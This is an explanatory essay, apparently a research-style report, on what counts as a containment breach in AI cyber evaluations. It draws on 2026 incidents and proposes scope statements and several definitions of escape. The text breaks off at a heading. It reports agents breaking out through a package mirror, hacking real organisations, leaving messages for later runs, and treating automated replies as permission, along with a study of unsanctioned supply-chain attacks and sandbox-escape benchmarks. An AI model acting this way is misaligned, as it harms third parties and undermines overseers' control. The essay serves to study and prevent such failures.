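# What counts as a containment breach when an AI test allows wide access

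## How AI agents are tested and why testers open the environment

AI developers and government institutes test advanced AI models for dangerous abilities, such as hacking, before their public release. They normally do so inside a closed computing environment, so that a successful attack harms nothing real. A containment breach is, loosely, a failure of that arrangement, but the term has no settled meaning. This began to matter between July and September 2026, when OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, all disclosed that models under test had acted against real organisations or people on the internet. OpenAI's models had broken through a barrier, while Anthropic's and Meta's had used a route to the internet left open by mistake, and AISI had opened one on purpose.

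Public accounts tended to group escapes with access given inadvertently. Claims Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026) opens with models from at least three firms that had "jumped onto the open internet", and only later distinguishes OpenAI's escape from the access others had given by mistake. Whether one word should cover all these events depends on what the testers had closed off and, separately, on what they had permitted.

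### Agents, runs and ranges

An AI agent is a model that works through many steps with tools such as a command line or a web browser, using the result of one step to choose the next. To find out how well an agent can hack, testers often set it a capture-the-flag task, an exercise that human security specialists also train on. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tasks in which testers give the model a fictional scenario, hide a piece of secret information (the flag) on another machine on the network, and tell the model to break in and retrieve it. They prescribe no method, because they want to see whether the model can find one. Since the task instructs the model to attack, it matters a great deal which machines count as targets.

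A cyber range is a simulated network on which agents practise such attacks. In the range test that led to AISI's disclosure, the agents had to compromise three connected simulated environments to reach the final flag, according to OpenAI (2026), whose model was among those tested. Irregular, which builds and runs security tests for several AI companies, describes another scenario in *Addressing Recent Incidents*. In it, the model helps a malicious employee of a medium-sized company survey the company's systems, find private keys, pull data out of a production database and try to avoid detection.

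A run is one attempt by an agent at one task, and testers need many of them. AISI tested seven models in 122 runs on two ranges. Irregular says that testing before a release takes at least thousands of simulations, usually within 48 to 72 hours, and that a single simulation can last hundreds of turns. People cannot review this volume by hand, and ordinary security alarms help little because the logs of a hacking test are full of hacking that the testers asked for. Anthropic acknowledged in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that, except in some high-risk tests, it had generally run automated reviews on a sample of transcripts after the fact.

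### What a sandbox isolates

The closed environment is called a sandbox. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) defines sandboxing for agents as running each component under explicit limits: a restricted view of the files, limited network access, and no credentials unless someone grants them.

The model itself usually runs outside the sandbox. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* describes how this works in Inspect, the institute's open-source testing software. The model sends a request, such as to run a piece of code. Inspect, which is also outside the sandbox, then runs the command inside it. The sandbox confines the effects of the agent's commands, so an "escape" in these tests means that commands took effect on systems the sandbox should have kept out of reach. It need not mean that a model copied itself onto the internet, and Anthropic says that none of its models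 did so in the three incidents it reported in July.

AISI's protocol sorts isolation along three axes:

- Tooling: which tools the model may call, and whether it can execute code at all.
- Host: whether the model can get out into, or compromise, the machine on which the sandbox runs.
- Network: what the sandbox can contact, including the internet.

Testers set these separately, so a sandbox can restrict one tightly and leave another open. In AISI's July test, virtual machines (simulated computers running on a real one) isolated the agents from the institute's other systems but left their internet connection open. In OpenAI's incident, according to its technical report, an agent gained full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox, but OpenAI's network controls still blocked it from the internet. It needed another flaw to get past them.

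Isolation protects the test results as well as outside systems. *AgentCanary* (2026), a framework for testing agents' security, gives every run its own temporary container to keep destructive operations away from other systems, prevent one run from contaminating the next, and let other testers repeat the conditions. An open network undermines this isolation. In AISI's test, one agent left accounts and instructions on GitHub, a public platform for sharing code, and later agents found and used them, so the runs from then on were no longer independent.

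### Why testers open it, and what it costs

The simplest reason testers open the environment is that agents need software. AISI's toolkit announcement points out that it is hard to predict which tools an agent will want in a long task. Testers therefore let the agent fetch its own. AISI gave its agents access to the open internet. OpenAI chose a narrower opening, a package mirror, which is an internal service that supplies software so that the sandboxes never have to contact public sources directly. The service, a product called Artifactory, had its own internet connection, and agents got out through it after finding flaws in it. OpenAI had also issued the agents a shared credential for downloading packages, which they used to leave one another messages on the service without exploiting any flaw. Even a narrow opening carries risk, but this one left a barrier that agents needed an exploit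 to get past, and the use of an exploit makes the event much easier to classify afterwards.

The second reason is realism. Human attackers have the internet, and Irregular argues that controlled access is "at times critical" because a threat scenario is less realistic without it. Its chief executive, Dan Lahav, told Bloomberg that a benchmark has to come as close as possible to the actual threat. A bare environment may also reveal to an agent that it is being tested. For *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?*, AISI placed OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox with almost no outside connection and asked it to find out where it was. The agent identified AISI by name, inferred an employee's full name and worked out that it was in an evaluation. AISI adds that removing clues may not help, since an empty environment is itself a clue, and a model that detects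 a test may behave differently or deliberately underperform.

These arguments are reasonable but unquantified. Irregular gives no figure for how far a sealed test understates a model's abilities, and the OpenClaw experiment concerns what an agent can detect. It does not show that internet access yields more accurate scores. Open access has a clearer risk, because an agent instructed to attack can reach real systems and may have trouble telling them from simulated ones. Anthropic notes that ranges commonly include realistic details, so such details don't reliably show that a target is real.

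The third reason is that safeguards can hide what a model is able to do. Companies ship their models with cyber classifiers, which are filters that block dangerous hacking activity. If a tester leaves the filters on, a low score may mean either that the model cannot carry out the attack or that a filter stopped it. Testers switch the filters off to learn whether the model can carry out the attack, because filters can fail and because the result helps decide how strong they must be. Anthropic says that switching them off is safe "only if the evaluation is appropriately contained", and that the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the behaviour in its July incidents.

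Running a model without filters is tolerable if the environment is sealed, and opening the network is less risky if the filters stay on. AISI removed both protections at once. The remaining safeguards were general security monitoring, which was not built to watch the test as it ran, and the models' own training in acceptable conduct. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) was surprised to find no network sandboxing, and wrote that with the filters off as well, attacks on real targets were "entirely unsurprising".

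AISI's *Incident Report* calls its configuration choices common practice in the testing of advanced models. That looks right for disabling filters, which OpenAI and Anthropic also did. There is less evidence that open internet access is common. Anthropic says that most of its own cybersecurity test environments have no internet connection, and AISI applied fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations. Joshua Saxe, a security specialist who formerly worked at Meta, told Scientific American that OpenAI's testing was "totally normal" and that the field had done it for years, but he was describing a test that OpenAI had meant to seal. He also said that models had become capable enough for a failed test to affect real systems, which applies to AISI's test too. AISI similarly says that it had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly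 enough.

Since then, testers have moved towards closed environments without ruling out open ones. Anthropic now asks its outside evaluators to run cyber tests with no internet access by default. Exceptions depend on whether it can reliably detect and halt a run that leaves its declared scope. AISI says it will require a positive justification for each grant of access. It paused its highest-risk cyber tests. By 1 October it was able to resume most of its evaluation work, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

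### Two boundaries

Suppose a homeowner goes away and asks a house-sitter to water the plants. The owner normally locks the study but leaves it unlocked this time so the sitter can reach the fuse box if the power fails. The sitter goes in and reads the letters on the desk. The sitter broke no lock but still did something the owner had not allowed.

The lock is a technical boundary, a limit that hardware, software or network settings enforce. The owner's permission is an authorisation boundary, a limit on what the sitter may do, whether or not anything enforces it. When the owner unlocked the door, they removed the technical boundary but left the authorisation boundary unchanged, so only the sitter's own restraint kept the sitter within it. If the sitter had picked the lock, that would have been an escape. If the owner had thought the door was locked when the latch was broken, the sitter would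 have entered through an unintended opening. In all three cases, reading the letters is a scope violation (an act outside the authorisation boundary).

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) also distinguishes between what an agent is permitted to do and what security controls let it reach "even if an agent acts beyond its intended permissions". OpenAI's account of AISI's test puts the "intended authorization boundary" at the edge of the simulated range. The agents were allowed to attack the networks named in the task and were to leave everything outside the range alone. But they had internet access for downloads, and could technically reach the whole public internet. The prompt listed the networks in scope and several systems out of scope, but it did not specify how the agents could and could not use that access.

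### The disclosures of July to September 2026

In the list below, "granted" means the testers deliberately gave the agent internet access, "mistaken" means they or a partner left it open by accident, and "forced" means the agent got past a working barrier. The dates show when each event was disclosed, and some of the events happened months earlier.

- 21 July, OpenAI, forced: agents got out through the package mirror and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and datasets.
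- 29 July, OpenAI again, forced: Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that an agent had also reached an asset belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company.
- 30 July, Anthropic, mistaken: three incidents, across six runs, in Irregular's test environment.
- 4 August, AISI, granted: unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, by models from Anthropic and OpenAI.
- 4 August, OpenAI, mistaken: a model in Irregular's environment exploited a real website.
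- 5 August, Meta, mistaken: a model hacked another company after an error by a testing partner, which Fortune (2026) identified as Irregular.
- By 7 August, the security startup Frontier Security, mistaken but disputed: Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, reached the internet, and Ticong (2026), in *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap*, reports an argument over the configuration.
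- 26 August, OpenAI, forced: its technical report added earlier episodes, including internet access that agents gained through the package mirror in May.
- 9 September, Anthropic, mistaken: Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth incident, from January, in an evaluation by the same partner.

The lines describe fewer than nine separate failures. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) places the Modal intrusion in the same chain of events as the attack on Hugging Face. Irregular said in August that its customers' later disclosures all stemmed from the issue that the first customer had made public on 30 July.

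In every case but one, the testers meant to keep the agent off the open internet, and it is clear which barrier failed or was missing. The exception is AISI's case, in which the agents used a connection that AISI had given them. AISI says that none of them tried to break out of the sandbox. Because the network was open on purpose, it is less clear what would count as a breach.

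## Writing down what the agent may do before the test

When testers deliberately give an agent network access, judging whether it breached containment means comparing what it did with what they had permitted. This is much easier if they have written a scope statement beforehand, a short document that records what the agent may attack, what it may use, and for what purpose.

### What a scope statement contains

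The model for such a document comes from penetration testing, in which an organisation hires people to break into its own systems and report the weaknesses. Testers and client first agree on rules of engagement. *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008), written for the US standards agency NIST, sets out what these rules should cover. They should list the network addresses of the systems that testers may attack, with a separate "exclude list" of systems they must leave alone, identified by address and preferably also by name. They should describe the permitted methods in some detail, including, for example, how testers will obtain any passwords they plan to crack. They should also state which activities are forbidden "in a way that leaves no room for interpretation", and give the criteria for halting the test and the process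 for resuming it. The leader of the test team and the client's senior managers should sign the rules.

Evaluators of AI agents need all of this, plus a few terms that human testers can more often leave unwritten. One is the purpose of each resource the agent receives. "Internet access" covers downloading a scanner, posting on a forum and renting a server, while "internet access, for downloading tools" lets a reviewer check whether an act fits the stated purpose. The statement should also list permitted and forbidden uses, because a purpose alone doesn't settle cases such as an agent opening an account on a website to download a tool. Credentials also need a stated purpose and a list of permitted and forbidden uses.

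The written statement needs a separate term covering real people and their accounts. Attackers routinely use social engineering, which means tricking people into granting access, so an agent told to act as a security expert may treat it as allowed. AISI makes this point about its own agents in its technical report, in a passage quoted in Schneier on Security's *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026). It also concedes that clearer instruction might have clarified the scope. The statement also needs stop conditions for the agent and for the staff watching it, and the name of whoever may change the terms.

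*Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (Siddik, 2026) proposes a similar protocol after comparing the July incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. The evaluator states the objective and scope, lists every tool, credential and route out of the environment, and tests those routes before the run. The evaluator also keeps network records and transcripts, and decides who pauses a run and who notifies outsiders. Siddik reports no trial of the protocol, but testing the routes beforehand takes little effort and would probably have revealed the open connection in Irregular's environment.

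### Three records of the same scope

In practice, the scope of an AI test is set in three places, and nothing ensures that they match. The prompt specifies what the agent should attack, the configuration determines what it can reach, and the developer and the evaluator have some agreement about how the test will run.

In AISI's test, the institute intended the agent to use the internet for downloading tools, but the configuration allowed access to the whole internet and the prompt didn't explain how to use it. The conflict was more direct in Irregular's test of OpenAI's models. OpenAI says the prompt said the models had no internet access, while a misconfiguration gave it to them. The fictional target's name also happened to match a real domain, so a model relying on its prompt had good reason to think the real website was part of the exercise.

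The third record is the hardest for outsiders to inspect. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* cites an unnamed source who said that the companies had not fully agreed on testing procedures and safeguards, so each side had its own expectations of how internet-enabled evaluations would run. It is unclear which test the source meant. The remark follows Axios' account of the OpenAI test at Irregular, but OpenAI says that test should have been offline, so "internet-enabled" fits AISI's test better. If the source did mean the Irregular test, then developer and evaluator disagreed about whether the agents should have internet access at all, which is worse than a wrong setting. One anonymous source can't settle this, but OpenAI promised on the same day to review how it agrees scope with outside testers, which suggests that the complaint had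 some basis.

The records should carry different weight when they conflict. The agreement establishes what the responsible people permitted, and the prompt is the agent's main evidence of what they permitted. The configuration determines only what the agent can reach. Evaluators can prevent most conflicts by writing the scope statement first, then copying its terms into the prompt and basing the network rules on it.

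### The Coalfire arrests

Human testers have run into the same problem, at much greater risk to themselves. In September 2019, Gary De Mercurio and Justin Wynn of the security company Coalfire entered the Dallas County Courthouse in Iowa at night. The state's court administration had hired Coalfire to test the building's security. When the two men set off an alarm, they followed procedure and waited for the police, then showed the deputies a letter of authorisation with the phone numbers of state officials. The deputies seemed satisfied, but after the county sheriff arrived, the men were jailed for most of a day and charged with burglary.

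According to KrebsOnSecurity (2020), the contract allowed the testers to impersonate staff, follow employees through doors and enter restricted areas, but barred them from forcing doors open or subverting alarms. The testers found a door unlocked, let it lock, and reopened it by slipping a plastic cutting board through the crack to work the latch. The sheriff counted that as forcing a door. He also said they had tried to turn off the alarm, which Coalfire denies. One official named in the letter did not answer the phone, and another said he didn't believe the men had permission for physical intrusions.

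In September 2019 the Associated Press (2019) reported that the contract provided for a "physical penetration test" of buildings and named the Dallas County Courthouse, although the state maintained it had hired Coalfire to test only electronic access to records. That October, the Associated Press (2019) reported that a law firm investigating for the court administration had found the contract ambiguous about entry after business hours. The firm thought the greatest problem was that the court administrators and Coalfire had failed to consider the counties, which provide security for their own courthouses. Coalfire's chief executive later said the company had not known that the county owned some of what it was testing. According to SANS, a security training organisation, the sheriff argued that the state could not authorise night-time entry to a county building.

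The parties had signed a contract but still disagreed about the method, the hours and whose permission counted. Prosecutors dropped the charges in January 2020. Six years later, Dallas County agreed to pay $600,000 to settle the testers' lawsuit. In *De Mercurio and Wynn’s Joint Statement on Settlement with Dallas County*, De Mercurio and Wynn (2026) insist that their work was authorised from the start. One commentator at SANS concluded from the case that testers must verify that whoever grants permission has the power to grant it. In 2019, Iowa's chief justice had already banned physical break-ins and after-hours entry by testers, and ordered court administrators to consult local officials and have a lawyer review every testing contract.

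### Where the comparison with human testers fails

A penetration test normally takes place on systems whose owner has agreed to it. Scarfone and colleagues add that if some of the systems sit on a third party's network, that party usually has to consent in writing too. In a cyber range, the targets are simulated, so nobody's consent is needed to attack them, but everything outside the range belongs to people who have never heard of the test. An evaluator can permit an agent to download software from GitHub but cannot waive GitHub's terms of service, which GitHub has confirmed AISI's agents broke.

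Human testers can also ask about scope during a penetration test. Scarfone and colleagues say the testers and the client's contact should meet to discuss any such question. An agent in an automated run usually has nobody to consult. Under the standard agent setup in Inspect, AISI's testing software, an agent that asks its operator a question gets an automatic reply telling it to proceed using its best judgement.

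Professional testers risk their careers and a criminal record if they overstep, and they have a fair idea of what a client would object to even if nobody wrote it down. Evaluators had been relying on models to show similar restraint. AISI says it had not previously been clear that models with alignment training, which is meant to make them behave acceptably, needed instructions against social engineering or other misuse of the internet.

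The prompt is part of the experiment, a complication that human testing hardly has. An evaluator who wants to know whether an agent respects limits without a reminder will not want to list every prohibition in the prompt. That is a legitimate reason to leave some terms out of the prompt, but not out of the agreement, and the network then has to enforce whatever the prompt omits.

### Checking that the task has a solution within scope

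A scope statement can be clear and still impossible to follow. If no route to the flag lies inside the permitted networks, an agent cannot retrieve the flag and stay in scope. AISI found something close to this in a number of its runs, where a misconfigured prompt led the agent to believe, wrongly, that it had to go beyond the intended scope to solve the task. The institute thinks that near-impossible tasks push models towards more transgressive solutions, but says this does not fully explain what happened, because in some runs the agent behaved the same way when it had the instructions it needed.

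To guard against this, a person or a script solves the task from beginning to end before the test, using only the information in the prompt, the tools the agent will have and the targets in scope. They repeat this whenever someone changes the range or the prompt. The prompt matters as much as the range because AISI's agents thought no solution existed when one did, so checking only the simulated network could have missed the fault. AISI is now adding checks that its tasks are correctly specified and solvable by the intended route.

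Without such a check, a reviewer who finds an agent outside its scope may not be able to tell whether it readily ignores limits or had contradictory orders and followed the one that the scoring rewarded. The transcripts may look much alike, but the first explanation is far more worrying. The capability result suffers too, since a failure to find the flag means little if nobody could have found it. Evaluators can reduce the pressure to leave the scope by letting a stuck agent give "no route found within scope" as a valid final answer.

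### How far a stated scope restrains an agent

Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, measured the effect of a clearer scope. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker plants malicious code in software that the target relies on, here open-source projects run by outsiders. The researchers, most of them at AISI, gave agents difficult hacking tasks with a stated target and an internet connection that seemed to be on by accident. Other AI models simulated the network, the websites and the project maintainers, and the researchers switched off the cyber classifiers.

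A model wrote 100 scenarios, and each was run five times, with up to 200 turns per run. Most runs opened with a summary of earlier work, as though the agent had already spent a long time on the task and failed. One sample summary lists 19 hours of failed attempts. The prompt for that sample included instructions not to give up if the first approach failed and to submit only the flag, so the agent had no obvious way to report that it was stuck.

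GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, tried to deliver malicious code to an outside project in 29% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6% of runs and GPT-5.5 in 0%, though the researchers tested GPT-5.5 on fewer scenarios. Some runs ended while the agent was still trying to create a fake account, so longer runs might have produced higher rates.

The prompts in these runs listed certain networks as in scope, but not the public internet. In the sample just described, the internet was not on the list of excluded systems either. The researchers then added one sentence: "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope." On the ten scenarios that had most often provoked out-of-scope behaviour in early testing, full attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs (52%) to 4 of 49 (8%).

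That large effect from a ten-word sentence is a strong argument for giving every scope statement a default rule as well as lists. Why it worked is less clear. The sentence may have closed a real gap in the instructions or reminded Astra of a limit it had already recognised. Astra's written reasoning supports both readings. In some runs, Astra justified an attack by saying that nobody had explicitly forbidden it, and in others it attacked after classifying the target as out of scope.

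Even so, stating the scope was not enough. The researchers chose these ten scenarios because they provoked attacks, so the 8% rate doesn't estimate how often attacks would occur in ordinary tests. With only 49 runs, the underlying rate for these scenarios could plausibly be from about 2% to 20%. But evaluators run tests hundreds of times, and an 8% rate would mean about eight attempted attacks on outsiders per hundred runs of such a task. A written rule that fails this often needs to be backed by a technical barrier.

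The study also found that, on the same ten scenarios, Astra asked its operator at least once to approve a specific action in 82% of runs. It always got Inspect's automatic reply about best judgement, and in 44% of runs it treated this as permission, sometimes after noting that the message was probably automated. The two older models never asked. We want agents to ask, so it seems perverse to answer with a message that they can mistake for approval. Evaluators could say in the automatic reply that it grants no new permission, or pause the run until a person answers.

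The main doubt about these results is that Astra often suspected a simulation and sometimes gave that as its reason for attacking. But it also attacked a target it had earlier described as probably real, and some of its evidence for a simulation was wrong. For example, it dismissed a file fingerprint as fake for having 63 characters, when the fingerprint had the correct 64. Souly and colleagues argue that the attacks violated the scope whether or not the targets were real. That seems right, but it doesn't show how often Astra would attack a project it firmly believed to be real.

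### A worked example

Suppose an evaluator runs a cyber range with three simulated networks and leaves the internet on so that agents can download tools. All the details here are invented. The scope statement might fit on one page:

| Item | Terms |
|---|---|
| Task | Retrieve the flag from the server on network C. |
| Targets in scope | Networks A, B and C of the range. |
| Targets out of scope | Everything else, including the scoring server, the machine that hosts the sandbox and every system on the internet. |
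| Purpose of internet access | Downloading published software and reading its documentation. |
| Permitted uses | Visiting public pages and downloading from them without logging in. |
| Forbidden uses | Posting or sending data, opening accounts, accepting connections from outside, scanning or attacking any site. |
| Credentials | The agent may use credentials it finds on the range, and only on the range. |
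| People and accounts | No contact with real people. No use of anyone's account outside the range, including accounts left by other agents. |
| Stop conditions | The agent stops and reports if it cannot tell whether a system belongs to the range, or if it finds no permitted route. Staff halt the run if they see a forbidden use. |
| Changes | Only the test lead may change these terms, in writing and before a new run. Automatic messages change nothing. |

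None of the following five acts would be an escape, because the open connection leaves no barrier to get past. The only question is whether each is a scope violation.

1. The agent downloads an attack script from a public code-sharing site and runs it against network B. This is within scope, since the script is published software and the target is on the list. An evaluator who wants agents to write their own attacks would have to add that.
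2. The agent finds a published walkthrough of the range and follows it to the flag. A walkthrough is neither software nor documentation for software, so using it is a violation. It harms nobody outside, but it ruins the score.
3. A tool will not install, and the agent posts a polite and truthful bug report on the project's public page. This is a violation too. The agent was pursuing the permitted purpose by a forbidden means, and a statement that gave only the purpose would have left the matter open to argument.
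4. A file on the range mentions a company's web address. The agent scans it, and the address turns out to belong to a real business. The site is not on networks A, B or C, so the scan is a violation. The agent may have taken the site for part of the simulation, which affects how a reviewer judges the agent but does not bring the site into scope.
5. A tool that the agent has installed sends usage statistics to its maker automatically. Read literally, this breaks the ban on sending data. The fault is in the drafting, though, and the sensible response is to record the event and add an exception before the next run.

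A reviewer could use the page to settle the first four cases in minutes, but the page would not have protected the business in the fourth. To protect it, the evaluator would have needed to filter the connection, allowing downloads from a fixed list of software sources and blocking everything else. That filter would also have stopped the bug report.

### What evaluators have changed since August 2026

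AISI has announced the most extensive changes. In August it committed to tightening internet controls, monitoring evaluations as they run, and reassessing how it designs them, and on 1 October it reported that it had done all three. Its stated design principle is now to assume that a capable model may try to act beyond its remit and to limit in advance how far it could get. This fits the Astra results well because it allows for an agent breaking the written scope.

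Anthropic now requires outside evaluators to test offline by default. As a side effect, an evaluator who wants an exception has to declare a scope precise enough that someone could notice if the test went outside it. Irregular is preparing a white paper on running cyber evaluations securely, and OpenAI plans to contribute.

OpenAI announced its own wider review. It covers how the company identifies higher-risk evaluations, agrees on scope, and assesses requests for internet access or lowered safeguards. It also covers the company's expectations for isolation, credentials, monitoring and stop conditions. The review includes most of the items in a scope statement but omits the wording of the agent's prompt, even though adding one sentence to the prompt greatly changed the behaviour of OpenAI's own model.

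## Choosing a definition of escape from the threat model

A reviewer can use a scope statement to decide whether the agent had permission for what it did, but not whether it escaped, because people use "escape" for several different failures. Which failure a tester should look for depends on the threat model, a statement of what the tester wants to protect, from whom or what, and how it could be harmed. A tester worried about its own servers needs to know whether the agent broke through a barrier, but the owner of a website that the agent attacked has little reason to care whether there was one.

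One test can involve several threats. *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) covers both harm that reaches the outside world and attacks that corrupt the test itself. If an agent alters its own score, the tester can no longer trust the result, even though nobody outside the test was hurt.

### Five definitions and four cases

Five definitions are in use, and each has a short name here:

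- Control: the agent got past a barrier that was in force.
- Leak: information passed through a channel that the tester had not approved.
- Permission: the agent did something outside its authorisation.
- Effect: the agent's act changed something for people outside the test.
- Loss of control: the agent operated beyond the control of the people responsible for it.

Four invented cases show how they differ. In each, the agent works on a cyber range, and its scope statement confines it to that range. In the last two, the statement also allows it to download software.

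- The host: the agent breaks out of its virtual machine, lists the files on the computer that runs it, and stops.
- The manual: staff meant to close the network but left a connection open by mistake. The agent uses it to read a public software manual.
- The shop: staff opened the internet for downloads. The agent finds a leaked password, logs in to a real shop's website and cancels a customer's order. Staff notice and halt the run.
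- The second agent: staff opened the internet for downloads. The agent rents a server and starts another agent on it, which keeps running after the test ends. Nobody notices.

| Definition | What it protects | Host | Manual | Shop | Second agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | The host and internal systems | Yes | No | No | No |
| Leak | Secrets | Yes | Yes | Depends on what staff approved | Depends on what staff approved |
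| Permission | Third parties and the tester's mandate | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Effect | People outside the test | No | No | Yes | Not yet |
| Loss of control | The ability to stop the agent | No | No | No | Yes |

Every case counts as an escape under some definitions but not others. The second agent is probably the most alarming of the four, yet it has not escaped in the control sense and has so far harmed no outsiders.

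### Defeating a control

The control definition suits a tester who treats the agent as untrusted code running close to valuable machines. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) applies a criterion of this kind in SandboxEscapeBench, a set of tasks in which an agent tries to break out of a container (a lightweight sandbox). The agent succeeds if it retrieves text from a file on the host machine, outside the container.

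A reviewer can check such a criterion without asking what the agent intended or what anyone had allowed, and a positive result shows engineers which barrier failed. AISI used the word in this sense when it wrote that its July incident was not an escape. In the same report, it called the agents' actions unsanctioned. The two statements are consistent, but a reader who takes "escape" to mean any serious overstepping may think the first plays down the second.

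Under the control definition, a tester who puts up fewer barriers leaves fewer ways to escape, and one who puts up none will never record an escape. This creates a bad incentive if outsiders treat the number of escapes as a measure of safety.

The definition also covers some trivial events. Suppose a filter mistakenly blocks an approved download site and the agent gets around it. The definition applies because the agent defeated a working barrier. The agent's willingness to do that is worth knowing about, but nothing the tester wanted to protect was at risk.

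### Lampson's confinement problem

A stricter definition comes from a problem in computer security. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered a customer who runs someone else's program on confidential data. Ordinary access controls can stop the program from reading the customer's other files, but they don't stop it from passing the data it was given to the program's owner, and the customer will generally see no sign of this. Lampson called preventing such leaks the confinement problem.

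He listed ways in which such a program could leak. It could remember the data until its owner next ran it, write the data to a file that the owner could open, or send the owner a message. It could encode some of the data in the bill for its services. It could even vary how heavily it used the computer, so that another program could decode a message from changes in the machine's speed. Apart from the program's own memory, Lampson sorted the channels into three kinds:

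- Storage: places where the confined program can write and an unconfined one can read.
- Legitimate channels: outputs the program needs to produce, such as the bill, which can carry extra information.
- Covert channels: effects that nobody intended as communication, such as the load on the system.

Forbidding a program to call any other program would be enough to confine it, provided it keeps no memory between uses. Lampson thought this "quite impractical", since even routine requests to the operating system can leak information. He therefore proposed that the customer must either trust or confine every program that the confined one calls. The customer would decide what went into the legitimate and covert channels, and the system would enforce this, if necessary by slowing the program down. Where enforcement was too burdensome, the customer could settle for limiting how much information leaked.

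An AI test has the same structure, with the tester as the customer and the agent as the program. OpenAI's package mirror, for example, was a program the agents could call, and it was neither confined nor safe to trust. The notes agents left on it went through storage.

Such a strict standard is reasonable when the tester is guarding information that nobody can take back once it leaks, such as test answers or a working password. A reviewer using the leak definition would also notice the case in which the agent only read manuals, defeating no control and doing no harm. This helps the tester find an unauthorised connection before an agent uses it to do harm.

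Most real systems leak a little, though, so a reviewer who applied the definition literally would constantly record breaches. An automatic usage report from an installed tool would count as a breach, just as a stolen password would. The definition also misses damage that involves no leak, such as an agent using a permitted tool to delete the tester's records.

The leak definition is especially awkward to apply when the internet is open. If staff approved the whole internet as a channel, the break-in at the shop went through an approved channel. If they approved only downloads, it didn't, and the leak definition gives nearly the same answers as the permission definition. Lampson's own rules are stricter than either reading because they require the customer to determine what the program sends. An agent with an open connection writes its own requests, so by his standard that agent was never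 confined.

### Acting without permission

The permission definition protects people who never agreed to take part in the test, and it keeps the test within the limits of what the tester has the right to allow. It sets the boundary at what the agent is authorised to do, whatever the agent can reach. Raftari (2026) applies this to credentials in *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance*, a comparison of the 2026 incidents. He discusses a test in which Google's Gemini model entered real organisations' systems, in two cases with credentials it had found in public, and notes that finding a credential did not authorise the model to use it.

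The industry group CoSAI gives the example of a gym's agent whose permissions specified which service it could call but not whose reservation it could act on. A sandbox could have restricted the agent to the right service without protecting any member's booking.

A limit can strongly affect what agents do even if nobody enforces it. This matters because one might object that such a limit is only a wish, and that it is unfair to say an agent breached a boundary the tester never built. Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Boundary*, tested the effect of unenforced limits in simulated office and computing tasks at the Chinese company Tencent. During long tasks, software often replaces the record of an agent's earlier steps with a summary. In one study, the researchers used summaries that kept the agent's progress but left out what it was forbidden to do. The agent could reach the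 goal by a permitted route, but a forbidden action was also available. The agents carried out a forbidden action in 62% of 250 runs. When the researchers restored the original rules and repeated the study, the rate fell to zero, although the forbidden action was still available.

The zero result is little reassurance for hard hacking tests, because these agents always had a permitted way to finish. The GPT-6 Astra agents that Souly and colleagues studied had already failed repeatedly, and some attacked outsiders even when the prompt ruled them out as targets. Still, the result shows that agents can stay within a stated limit in practice, which is a good reason to record when an agent crosses it.

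Ying and colleagues also kept the authorisation fixed when they removed the rules from the agent's view, so breaking a rule the agent could no longer see still counted as a violation. This applies the permission definition correctly, because the definition concerns the act. Whether an agent is less to blame if it didn't know the rule is a separate question.

The main drawback is that all four cases are violations under this definition, which gives no way to rank them. Reading a manual over a stray connection is in the same category as leaving an unknown agent running on a rented server. A reviewer also needs the tester to have written down a clear scope before the test.

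The permission definition also misses some wrongs to third parties. If a tester authorises an agent to attack a stranger's website, the agent stays within its permission, but the stranger is still wronged. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026), a study of the incidents by two Georgetown University researchers, deals with this by always naming whose rule the agent broke, whether the user's, the developer's or a third party's, since these can conflict. Reviewers using the permission definition should do the same.

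### Changing something for outsiders

People who may have been affected by an agent most need to know what it did to them. Ying and colleagues include this in their formal definition of loss of control, which requires that the operator had not authorised the action, that the action changed the observable state of the environment, and that nothing interrupted the change. Considering a forbidden action, or attempting one that the system blocks, does not count.

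This lets a reviewer work from records of what happened, without guessing at the agent's motives. Their "external" effects include changes to the operator's own systems, such as deleted emails, so a definition meant to protect outsiders has to be narrower. It also has to keep the condition about authorisation. Otherwise a permitted download would count as an escape, because it leaves an entry in the website's logs.

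Lemieux and Abouzeid reject using outcomes to judge whether an agent's departure from the rules is acceptable, and their reasons apply here. Nobody knows the outcome when someone has to decide whether to stop the agent, and it may depend on luck or other people's care. In AISI's case, a human maintainer kept malicious code out of an open-source project by refusing it. If the maintainer had been less careful, the agent's conduct would have been the same but the effect much worse.

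Those are strong reasons not to use effects to decide whether a breach occurred, but weaker reasons not to record them, since a tester needs to know the effects to warn people and repair damage. The record must stay open for cases like the second agent, whose entry is "not yet" because it is still running.

### Losing control of the agent

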